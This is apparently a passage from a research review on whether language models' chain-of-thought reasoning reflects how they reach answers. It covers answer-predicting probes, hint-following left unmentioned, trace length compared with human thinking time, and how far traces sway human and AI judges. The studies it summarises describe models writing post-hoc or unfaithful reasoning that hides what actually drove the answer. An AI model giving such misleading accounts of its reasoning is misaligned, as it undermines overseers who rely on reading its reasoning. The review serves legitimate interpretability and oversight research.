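Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, combined forced answers with probes in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether each partial trace had revealed an answer. They called the reasoning performative when the probe could predict the answer long before Gemini could detect one in the trace.

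They compared MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, with GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the reader caught up only later. On the science questions, all three started much lower and improved as the reasoning went on. For R1, the gap between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose was 0.417 on recall questions and 0.012 on science questions. For gpt-oss-120b, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so early commitment was less common on the harder questions but still occurred.

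Two of R1's traces show the contrast. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90% from the beginning. When asked what a line of code would print in Python 3, R1 first gave reasons for the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. The trace then mentioned the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. An experimenter who stopped the trace at 90% would have wrongly concluded that the choice was already made.

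Boppana and colleagues also examined the points where R1's reasoning showed backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 traces on recall questions, the probe's confidence started above 90% and never fell below it. These traces had about 2 such points per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. The difference supports the idea that backtracking reflects real uncertainty, but the rate in the confident traces is too high for the abstract's claim that it occurs "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts of belief.

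The timing of backtracking was also inconsistent. On recall questions, R1 backtracked about twice as often after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but not on science questions. In gpt-oss-120b, backtracking tended to come before the shift. Backtracking is therefore a sign that the model is less certain, but it doesn't reliably mark when its answer changes.

Boppana and colleagues' probe combined activity from many tokens. Ordinary linear probes, which look at one token at a time, did little better than chance on these long traces. The AUC in the tool experiment may therefore have dropped early in the reasoning because the information was stored at other tokens. The same limitation weakens the evidence from the mid-reasoning readings in *Why2Speak*, which came from single tokens. It doesn't weaken the evidence from the reading taken before the reasoning, because the same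 kind of probe worked there on the model trained to answer directly.

Reasoning written after a choice can still be informative. Lanham and colleagues point out that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc.

### Early answers that give way

An early answer may also be only tentative. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small standard models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They probed each model just before it began to reason. In a separate test, they replaced its reasoning with dots or with a similar chain of thought that pointed to the wrong answer. The ranges cover the five models.

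| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

One anachronism question was whether a soldier at Iwo Jima could have had an iPhone. The probe predicted the answers to these questions almost perfectly, and the models could usually reach them without their own reasoning. Yet misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model. A high AUC therefore shows that the probe can predict a model's likely answer when nothing intervenes, but it does not show how easily that answer can be changed.

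On logical deduction, early answers were harder to predict, and reasoning often raised accuracy, from 65.4% to 89.6% for Gemma 2 9B. As in *Reasoning Theater*, the choice was least settled in advance on the task where reasoning helped most.

Steering also changed these models' answers. One model normally judged a statement about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw to be implausible. When Cox and colleagues steered it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the statement. In other cases, the model stated correct facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. These cases suggest that something other than the written reasoning produced the answer, as do the patience questionnaires, where the text sometimes argued for one choice and the model gave another.

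The size of the effect is hard to judge without a control. Pushing the models equally hard in a random direction also changed many answers, in some cases about half, as expected on yes-or-no questions if the push makes a model answer at random. Pushing in the probe's direction changed more answers. But Cox and colleagues kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have changed that answer directly instead of changing a choice made earlier.

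They then repeated the tests on a reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b. Its answers were much less predictable before it wrote its reasoning on every task except anachronisms. Steering had hardly any effect on any task, including anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that training with reinforcement learning makes the answer depend more on the written reasoning. Results from one model can't establish that, and Qwen3-4B, another reasoning model, was easy to steer when choosing tools.

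### Detecting rationalisation

Early signals could still warn that a model is about to rationalise. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained nonlinear probes to predict whether a hint would change the model's answer, excluding traces that openly mentioned the hint. Before any reasoning was written, average AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. Given one case where the hint changed the answer and one where it didn't, a probe with an AUC of 0.75 would rank them the wrong way round a quarter of the time, so the signal is useful but far from reliable.

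GPT-5 nano was shown a model's prompt, reasoning and answer, and had to judge whether the hint had changed the answer or the model would have given it anyway. It did about as well as a probe used before the reasoning began. A probe used at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, especially for Qwen and Gemma.

Another probe was trained to identify which option the hint had pointed to, to show when the hint was present in the model's activity. For Qwen on MMLU with an expert's suggestion, the probe's accuracy at one layer was 99% at the start, fell close to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and rose to 95% at the end. The model may have returned to the hint when it was ready to answer, although the middle readings again come from single tokens. Probes could also identify the hinted option at the end when the model had rejected that option, so detecting the hint doesn't prove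 that the model used it.

The early probe may have detected that the model was unsure of the answer and therefore easy to sway, rather than that it had decided to follow the hint. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives some support to this reading. In that study, models with a strong prior belief tended to give the same answer with and without reasoning, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when the prior belief was weak. Counting how often reasoning leaves an answer unchanged would therefore miss many of the cases in which an unmentioned hint determined the answer.

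## Whether longer reasoning means deeper thinking

A reasoning model may keep writing long after its answer has stopped changing, so a long trace isn't always a sign of long deliberation. Whether it is a sign of deep thinking depends on what "deep" means. It could mean only that the model does more computation, that it does more computation on harder problems, or that it deliberates somewhat as a person does.

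A longer trace always involves more computation, even if the model is stuck in a loop, because each token requires another pass through the network. The other two claims need evidence, and most of it comes from comparing trace length with the time people spend on the same problems.

### Token counts and human response times

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues made this comparison in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (PNAS, November 2025) by timing people and counting the models' reasoning tokens. A model's running time would have been a poor measure because it depends on the hardware (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*).

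*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports correlations between token counts and human response times on seven tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judging whether statements are consistent, working out relations between items, intuitive judgments about causes, and ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 across them.

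The correlation of 0.57 is across problems of the same kind, so if people take longer over one syllogism than another, R1 tends to write more about it too. The two measures share about a third of their variation (0.57 squared). The match varied by task. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gives the original correlations as 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relations.

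De Varda and colleagues calculated the 0.97 correlation from each task's average human time and average token count, so it is based on only seven points, two of which are arithmetic tasks. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.80 to 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the tasks differ in more than difficulty. People took the least time and models used the fewest tokens on arithmetic, and both measures were highest on ARC, whose coloured grids take longer to read or describe than a sum, however much thought they need.

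Hu and Wang left ARC out and tested two other models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The correlation across the six remaining tasks was about 0.89. With only six points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.99.

### The exchange in PNAS

PNAS published three critical letters in 2026, along with replies from de Varda and colleagues. Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without working alike. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is still a finding that needs an explanation, and that their claim concerns how each system distributes its effort, not the steps it takes.

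*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty when reasoning about content* (2025), a study of content moderation, offers one such explanation. Two systems that differ internally can still distribute effort similarly if each adapts to the structure of the task. If so, the correlation may show that models do more computation on harder problems, but not that they deliberate as people do.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, doubted even the weaker claim. They ran gpt-oss-120b on six of the tasks at several levels of effort and with no reasoning trace. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, which take people longer. They suggested that models learn from examples in which harder problems have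 longer solutions, and reproduce that pattern without needing the extra computation.

Their accuracy result is weaker than it looks, because longer reasoning has little room to improve the score of a model that already gets nearly everything right. Arthur found that higher effort did raise accuracy on the hardest third of another set of problems. The results without a reasoning trace are harder to dismiss. If gpt-oss-120b could do most of these tasks without writing anything, the length of its traces can't measure how much written work the tasks required.

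In the third letter, Yueqing Hu argued that a trace may steer the text that follows without representing the model's actual computation. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace doesn't have to be faithful for its length to match the effort of human thinking. They are right, since a model could write more on harder problems regardless of what the words meant. But for the same reason, a match in length isn't evidence that the words describe how the model reached its answer.

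### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Tianhong Wang then tested how well the models' token counts matched human response times at different effort settings, running the two gpt-oss models on the six tasks at low, medium and high effort. They expected that the match might improve with more effort, or might be best at medium effort. But the average correlation within tasks was almost identical at the three settings. The individual correlations were all positive, ranging from 0.24 to 0.91.

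Hu and Wang conclude that a model learns in training how to divide its effort among problems, and that the effort setting only limits the total. But the setting hardly changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, traces were about as long at high effort as at low effort, and on the other tasks the change was small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang themselves say in their methods that an unchanged match is uninformative if the setting doesn't change trace length.

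Even a setting that worked might have left the correlation unchanged. They correlated the logarithms of tokens and times, and if high effort doubled the length of every trace, then:

log(2 × tokens) = log 2 + log(tokens)

Adding the same amount to every value doesn't change a correlation, so the test could detect a change only if it altered which problems received more text. The statistical tests were also inconclusive. The data were about 2.4 times as likely if effort made no difference as if it did, which is below the usual threshold of three for moderate evidence.

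Their closer look at arithmetic is more informative. They compared addition with subtraction, sums with and without a carry, two numbers with three, and one-digit numbers with two-digit ones. The models wrote more on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. The effort setting barely affected arithmetic, so these are little more than 16 comparisons repeated three times, but the pattern is still consistent. It conflicts with Vankov and colleagues' result for one- and two-digit sums, which came from only 12 problems.

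The carry comparison is the most useful because it uses problems of equal length, such as 27 + 15, which needs a carry, and 23 + 15, which doesn't. People took significantly longer over carries when the problems were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. gpt-oss-120b also wrote significantly more for carries in digits, while gpt-oss-20b did not reproduce the human pattern as well. A tendency to write more about longer problems can't explain gpt-oss-120b's longer responses to carries.

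Hu and Wang describe an earlier experiment, by Hu and other colleagues, that counts against a simple version of the trained-pattern explanation. Models trained to copy the traces of reasoning models matched human response times much less closely than the originals did, with an average correlation of 0.34 instead of 0.64. If the match came only from imitating long solutions to hard problems, the copies would probably have kept more of it. Reinforcement learning seems to contribute something that imitation doesn't, though the copies may also have been weaker in other ways.

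### Success and failure on the same problem

Two students can both find the same exam question hard, yet one gives up after a minute and the other fills three pages. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, looked for differences like this in the data that de Varda and colleagues had released. (Han-yu Wang isn't Hu's co-author.)

Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. This removes the confounding effect of difficulty. The analysis gave each problem its own baseline:

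log(time or tokens) = baseline for the problem + β × (1 if the answer was right, 0 if wrong)

On the ARC puzzles, β was 0.24 for people, so their successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones (e^0.24 = 1.27). For models, β was −0.23, so successful traces were about 21% shorter than failed ones. The table gives the results for all three tasks as percentages.

| Task | Successful human attempts, compared with failed ones | Successful model traces, compared with failed ones |
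|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Intuitive reasoning | about 10% longer (uncertain) | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

Relational reasoning is an exception, because successful attempts were longer for both people and models. But when Wang analysed people and models together on the problems they shared, the models' successful traces were shorter on this task as well. Each model made only five to eight errors on it, so neither result is secure.

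Across ARC puzzles, the reasoning models tended to write more on those that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. So a model can resemble people in which problems it spends longest on but differ in when it stops.

People's failed attempts at the ARC puzzles may have been shorter because some people gave up early. The fastest quarter of these attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, while the slowest quarter had a median of 79, so others apparently kept trying. The models' failed ARC traces contained more hedging words, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of the same length. Their failed relational traces contained more repetition.

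Wang explains the difference with a standard idea from research on limited reasoning:

value of another step = expected improvement in the answer − cost of the step

A person who sees no way forward stops, because more thinking takes effort and is unlikely to help. A model may continue because further reasoning still seems likely to improve its answer, or because longer output carries little penalty. The second explanation fits R1-Zero, whose training did not penalise length.

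The comparison is seriously limited because the data contain only one attempt by each model at each problem. Comparing models on the same problem therefore means comparing one that failed with another that succeeded, which doesn't show that a given model writes more when it fails. The natural-length experiments by Gema and colleagues, which compared a model's different answers to the same question, support that claim for some tasks. The pattern isn't unique to reasoning models, since DeepSeek-V3, a standard model, also wrote more when it got relational problems wrong.

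### Where the match appears and disappears

A model might write more on a syllogism simply because it has learned which forms are difficult. Arthur tried to avoid this by testing abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". Participants had to decide whether Alec had jumped up in front of everyone or his phone had rung during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, but the problem's form doesn't show how hard it is.

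In the study, 120 people each answered 40 of 160 such problems. People took longer to answer longer problems (correlation 0.67), so Arthur removed the effect of problem length. The remaining correlation between human response times and the number of reasoning tokens ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. For gpt-oss-20b, averaging many runs at the recommended temperature raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55, probably because a single trace is a noisy measure.

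This is good evidence that the match extends beyond problems with an obvious formal structure, but weaker evidence that reasoning training produced the match. DeepSeek-V3, when prompted to think step by step, reached 0.20, which was not statistically significantly different from R1's 0.33.

R1 also tended to get the same problems wrong as people did. People were right 82.5% of the time on problems R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong. Arthur takes such shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning rather than recalling answers. But people did slightly worse than guessing on the problems R1 missed, so some of those problems may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

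The match largely disappeared in a study of made-up words. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, gave models two Italian experiments, each already completed by 60 people. In one, they chose whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" was closer in meaning to "alcolismo", the Italian for alcoholism. In the other, they matched a made-up word to one of two real ones.

The team compared human times with the number of reasoning tokens R1 and o4-mini used under two prompts in each experiment. Only one of the eight correlations was statistically significant, a weak 0.28 for o4-mini. Even if there were no relationship, at least one of eight independent tests would reach significance about a third of the time. However, each experiment had only 50 items, so the study could easily have missed a correlation of 0.2.

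The task may also explain the result. People seem to judge made-up words by how their parts resemble real words, so there is little to work out in steps. When both options were made-up words, the two reasoning models agreed with people no more often than chance. If the models missed the cues people used, there is no reason to expect them to find the same items difficult.

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) at Arizona State University measured a maze's difficulty exactly, as the number of operations the A* algorithm needs to solve it. They compared this number with the length of traces from a small transformer that had learned to copy A*'s traces. Trace length correlated with difficulty on new mazes of the same kind as those in training, but not on a very different kind of maze.

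The network did especially badly on grids with no walls, solving only five of 100. On some of the easiest, it kept generating text until it reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data, not how much computation the problem needs.

The maze results show that trace length can follow familiarity instead of difficulty, but not that it does so in large reasoning models, because the maze network learned only by imitation. In Hu's experiment, models that learned by copying traces matched human response times less well than models trained by reinforcement learning. Familiarity could still explain part of the match between trace length and human response times, since people are also slower on unusual problems.

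Some evidence suggests that reasoning models divide their effort badly and that training can help. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a method that trains models to spend about as much reasoning on a combined problem as on its parts combined. The method reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model's deviation from this pattern by 40.5% and raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by an average of five points. It also did better than ordinary training on worked solutions, which suggests that dividing effort well is useful in itself.

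### The deep-thinking ratio

Counting tokens treats every token as equal, but a model may need less computation to write "and" than the result of a sum. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures how many of the network's layers each token passes through before the model's prediction settles, which gives "deep" a more literal meaning.

After each layer, they calculate what the model would predict as the next token if the network ended there. They then compare that prediction with the final one:

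difference = H(average of the two predictions) − average of their H values

H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. The difference is 0 when two predictions are identical and 1 when they give probability to entirely different tokens. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the final layer gives the first a 90% chance. The difference is 0.53 for a layer that gives that token a 10% chance and 0.15 for a layer that gives it 50%.

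A prediction settles at the first layer where the difference is 0.5 or less, so it can settle well before it matches the final one. A deep-thinking token is one that settles only in roughly the last 15% of layers. In a network with 36 layers, that means layer 31 or later. The measure for a whole response is:

deep-thinking ratio = deep-thinking tokens / all tokens

In an example from gpt-oss-120b, words such as "and" often settled in early layers, while results after an equals sign settled in later ones. The answer, 13, settled in earlier layers once the model had written it. This fits the idea that written steps work as a kind of memory, because a model can copy a number more easily than calculate it.

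The team tested eight models or effort settings on three mathematics competitions and GPQA-Diamond, with 25 responses to each question. They sorted the responses into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and calculated each group's accuracy, then repeated this with the responses sorted by length. Across the 32 combinations of model and test, accuracy's correlation averaged 0.687 with the deep-thinking ratio and −0.594 with length.

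Longer responses were therefore usually less accurate. The three exceptions all came from gpt-oss-120b at low effort, where the model may have been writing too little, so that extra text still helped.

The deep-thinking ratio is only a slightly better predictor of accuracy than brevity. Brevity's correlation with accuracy is 0.594 (the length correlation with its sign reversed), and it was the stronger of the two in 12 of the 32 combinations. Each correlation comes from just five points, so individual values can be high by chance. The groups appear to mix responses to different questions, in which case question difficulty could explain part of both results. The two measures may also overlap, because a trace full of phrases like "let me check that again" is longer and probably has a smaller share of deep-thinking tokens.

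Choosing among several answers to the same question is a better test because it holds difficulty constant. Chen, Peng and colleagues generated 48 answers per question, kept the half with the highest deep-thinking ratios and took a majority vote. With this method, gpt-oss-120b at medium effort scored 94.7% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 92.7% for a vote over all 48 answers and 87.3% for a vote over the shortest half. The AIME has 30 problems, so the gain over using every answer is less than one problem, but the method cut token use by about half.

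The saving came from calculating the ratio on only the first 50 tokens of each answer and stopping the less promising ones. Using 50 tokens worked as well as using the whole response. This is odd for a measure of how hard a model thinks, because the model has barely begun a competition problem by then. The ratio may partly reflect how a model starts an answer, or how well it has understood the question, rather than the depth of the reasoning that follows.

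## Whether written reasoning makes people accept wrong answers

Readers may trust an answer more because its reasoning trace is long, even though length is an unreliable guide to how much reasoning the model did. If traces make wrong answers more convincing, readers will lose some of the benefit of the model's better choices. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which people judge answers with and without the reasoning.

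### Exam answers with and without a trace

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested people on answers they could follow but probably couldn't check. Participants were high-school graduates, who judged whether each of DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry was correct. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgment, which gave them some reason to take care.

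There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace in under 250 words, written by GPT-4o mini
- the answer with a one-sided explanation by DeepSeek-V3, whose prompt asked it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong
- the answer with arguments both for and against it, also by DeepSeek-V3

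The summary matters because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users something like it instead of the raw trace.

Two measures describe how often people fall for errors:

misjudgment rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (misjudgment rate) | False trust | Judgments that were correct |
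|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted far more right answers with the trace than with the answer alone, but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. Only the one-sided explanation led people to accept more of both. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are both "persuasive but not informative", because they lead people to accept more answers whether or not the answers are right, but their figures support this only for the one-sided explanation.

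When people saw only the answer, they accepted right answers just 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The gap was 21 points when they also saw the reasoning trace, and the same when they saw arguments for and against the answer, which is the format the researchers recommend. By this measure, the trace was as informative as the arguments. The researchers write in their introduction that traces and explanations increased false trust, but false trust was highest when people saw only the answer. In a footnote, they suggest that these people knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones.

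### How much could be chance

Each percentage for right or wrong answers comes from about 100 judgments. (Two of the groups seem to have had 24 people instead of 25.) For a misjudgment rate of 54%, the standard error is:

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 100) ≈ 0.05

The true rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower, and the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 14 points. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points, just above the margin of about 13 points for that comparison. The true margins are somewhat wider, because each person made four of the judgments in a cell, and a trusting person may accept all four.

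The trace left the misjudgment rate unchanged in this sample, but the same margin applies here, so a true increase of more than 10 points could go undetected in a study of this size. The 3.8-point rise for the one-sided explanation could also easily be due to chance.

The researchers' statistical tests used the arguments for and against as the baseline. On wrong answers, only the one-sided explanation differed significantly from that baseline (p = 0.017, compared with p = 0.139 for the full trace). A simpler comparison in the same appendix gives a range that includes zero difference even for the one-sided explanation, so this finding is fragile too.

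### When people found the trace helpful

After each judgment, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the traces R1 produced while working on the answer, 64.0% of the summaries, and 83.0% of the one-sided explanations a different model wrote afterwards.

People who found a trace helpful accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. Those who found it unhelpful accepted 35.6% of answers and were right 66.7% of the time. The counts behind these percentages are more revealing:

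| Trace rating | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Unhelpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

When people found the trace helpful, they accepted nearly all the answers, including 84% of the wrong ones. They were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they found the trace unhelpful. This suggests that traces were useful partly because they helped readers notice errors, perhaps through signs of uncertainty or confusion in R1's reasoning. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

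The trace also seems to have helped only when people didn't already know the answer. On problems that participants said they might solve with more time, 61.7% of judgments were correct with the trace and 47.4% with the answer alone. On problems they said they couldn't solve, the figures were 58.9% and 46.7%. But on problems where they said they knew the answer immediately, the figures were 63.6% with the trace and 80.0% with the answer alone. Each of these groups includes only some of the judgments, so chance could even more easily explain the differences.

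Participants had about 20 minutes for the whole study, or roughly two and a half minutes per problem. Many probably skimmed the longer traces, as people do in ordinary use. A professional with an hour might find more errors.

### Better answers and more persuasive errors

Half of the answers in this experiment were wrong by design, which makes false trust much higher than it would be for a good model. If a is the share of answers that are right, c is the share of right answers that people accept, and m is the misjudgment rate, then:

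false trust = (1 − a) × m / [(1 − a) × m + a × c]

The first two rows below use the acceptance rates for the full trace. The third row is a hypothetical case in which the better model's errors are much more persuasive.

| Model's accuracy | Misjudgment rate | Right answers accepted, per 100 answers | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 37.5 | 27.0 | 41.9% |
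| 90% | 54% | 67.5 | 5.4 | 7.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 67.5 | 9.0 | 11.8% |

In the third row, people miss nine errors out of ten but accept only a third as many wrong answers as in the first row. Even if they missed every error, they would accept 10 wrong answers instead of 27. A better model leaves people with more wrong answers only if the misjudgment rate rises by a larger factor than the number of errors falls. In the pension fund example, thinking halved the model's errors but the clerks' misjudgment rate doubled, so they accepted as many wrong answers as before. Persuasive errors are therefore most worrying where reasoning improves accuracy only slightly.

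The acceptance rates will probably also change as a model improves, because people adjust their trust to what they have seen. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors make a series of diagnoses with a simulated AI assistant and rate their trust in it after each one. When doctors had first disagreed with the assistant, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% at other times.

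### Planted errors

The exam study used whatever mistakes R1 happened to make, so it can't show which kinds of mistake readers miss. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) added mistakes deliberately. Each of their 800 participants saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers took sound reasoning by GPT-4V, left some chains intact and altered others by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail absent from the picture and description.

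| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and invented details, and trusted the system less when the reasoning contained them. This is evidence that a fluent chain of thought does not always persuade readers. Missing steps were much harder to notice, probably because nothing in the text looks wrong. Some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state. When Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six models, missing steps were the most common fault.

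Half of the verdicts disagreed with the benchmark's label for the situation, and whether a verdict matched the label affected trust more than the quality of the reasoning did. With intact reasoning, trust averaged 4.45 when the verdict matched the label and 1.97 when it didn't. With contradictory reasoning and a matching verdict, it still averaged 3.10, so people trusted bad reasoning for a verdict they probably shared more than sound-looking reasoning for one they probably rejected. They also reported errors in 27% of the intact chains when the verdict didn't match the label, but only 4% when it did.

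Written reasoning seems most likely to mislead readers who already expect the answer it supports, because they have little motive to examine the argument. Most readers of the exam problems had no strong expectation, so they could learn more from the reasoning.

People who missed a planted error reported nearly as much trust (3.12) as people who read unaltered reasoning (3.23), while those who noticed one reported 1.99. Missing the error may have preserved their trust, or trusting readers may have looked less carefully. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers could choose who saw an error but not who noticed it.

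### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied the wording of the reasoning. A hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and a confident one used "definitely" and "it is evident that". Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Average trust hardly changed, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 respectively.

The researchers conclude that confident wording makes readers less critical. This is plausible, but the percentages seem to include the intact chains, where reporting an error is a mistake, so some of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. Across the three kinds of flawed chain alone, the average would be about 58%. Confident wording made people less willing to report an error, but these averages don't show how much worse it made them at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

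These were short chains about moral questions, and the researchers added the hedges and flourishes. Reasoning models often write "wait" and "maybe" unprompted, so a raw trace may sound less certain than a polished summary of it. In the exam study, people made fewer correct judgments with the summary (57.5%) than with the full trace (60.5%). This fits the idea, but the difference is far too small to confirm it.

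### Does reasoning make a model's stated confidence more accurate?

Persuasive errors would matter less if models gave accurate warnings about which answers to doubt. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. Researchers usually group answers by stated confidence and calculate:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

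If a model claims 90% confidence on every answer and is right 70% of the time, its calibration error is 0.20.

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with standard counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy can't explain all of this improvement. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's outputs answered 72.7% of questions correctly, compared with 71.8% for the standard version, but its calibration error was 0.042, compared with 0.129. The standard version gave a confidence of about 85% or 95% on more than four-fifths of the questions.

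The comparison of Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off should have been the best one, but it is unreliable. The published figures with thinking on are identical to those for a different model, QwQ, in every column of both main tables, so one set is probably a copying error.

The same study has better evidence that the text matters. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as their traces went on, and it got significantly worse when Yoon and colleagues removed the passages in which a model explored alternatives or revised its view. Standard models also became better calibrated when the prompt included examples of that kind of reasoning.

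A test with a known right level of confidence gives a similar result. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) told 11 models a person's sex and current age. Each model guessed the person's age at death and gave the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers took the true probability from US life tables. The average calibration error was 0.037 for reasoning models and 0.150 for the others, although the two groups' guesses were almost equally good. The group without extended reasoning included some old or small models, such as Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 3.1 8B, which probably widened the gap. Across all the researchers' tests, the models' average stated confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

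Giving a reasoning model more time to think can make it more overconfident. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, and larger thinking budgets made them more overconfident. Letting a model search for evidence raised accuracy to 89.3%. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that deeper reasoning made models more sure of their wrong answers on questions they got wrong at every level of effort. It also found that calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude from low to high effort.

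*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports that longer reasoning made models more cautious on tasks with several correct solutions. Models that reasoned briefly stayed confident on harder tasks, where they missed more of the solutions.

One likely explanation for these differences is that thinking improves calibration when it can turn up something new, such as another solution or a reason for doubt. If the model lacks a fact, more thinking only produces more arguments for the same guess. This can't be the whole explanation, though. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence before and after solving logic problems, where thinking should help. The model's calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472, and the chance that it gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one fell from about 77% to 70%.

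### AI judges

Developers often use one model to judge another's answers, and the judge can also accept a wrong answer because the reasoning looks good. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, gave ten judge models the same answers with and without the reasoning. In one test, the answers came from Qwen3-8B, which got 23.2% of 500 factual questions right. The paper reports the judges' errors as shares of all answers, so the percentages below have been recalculated as shares of the wrong answers or of the right answers.

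| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with the trace | Right answers rejected, without → with the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% |
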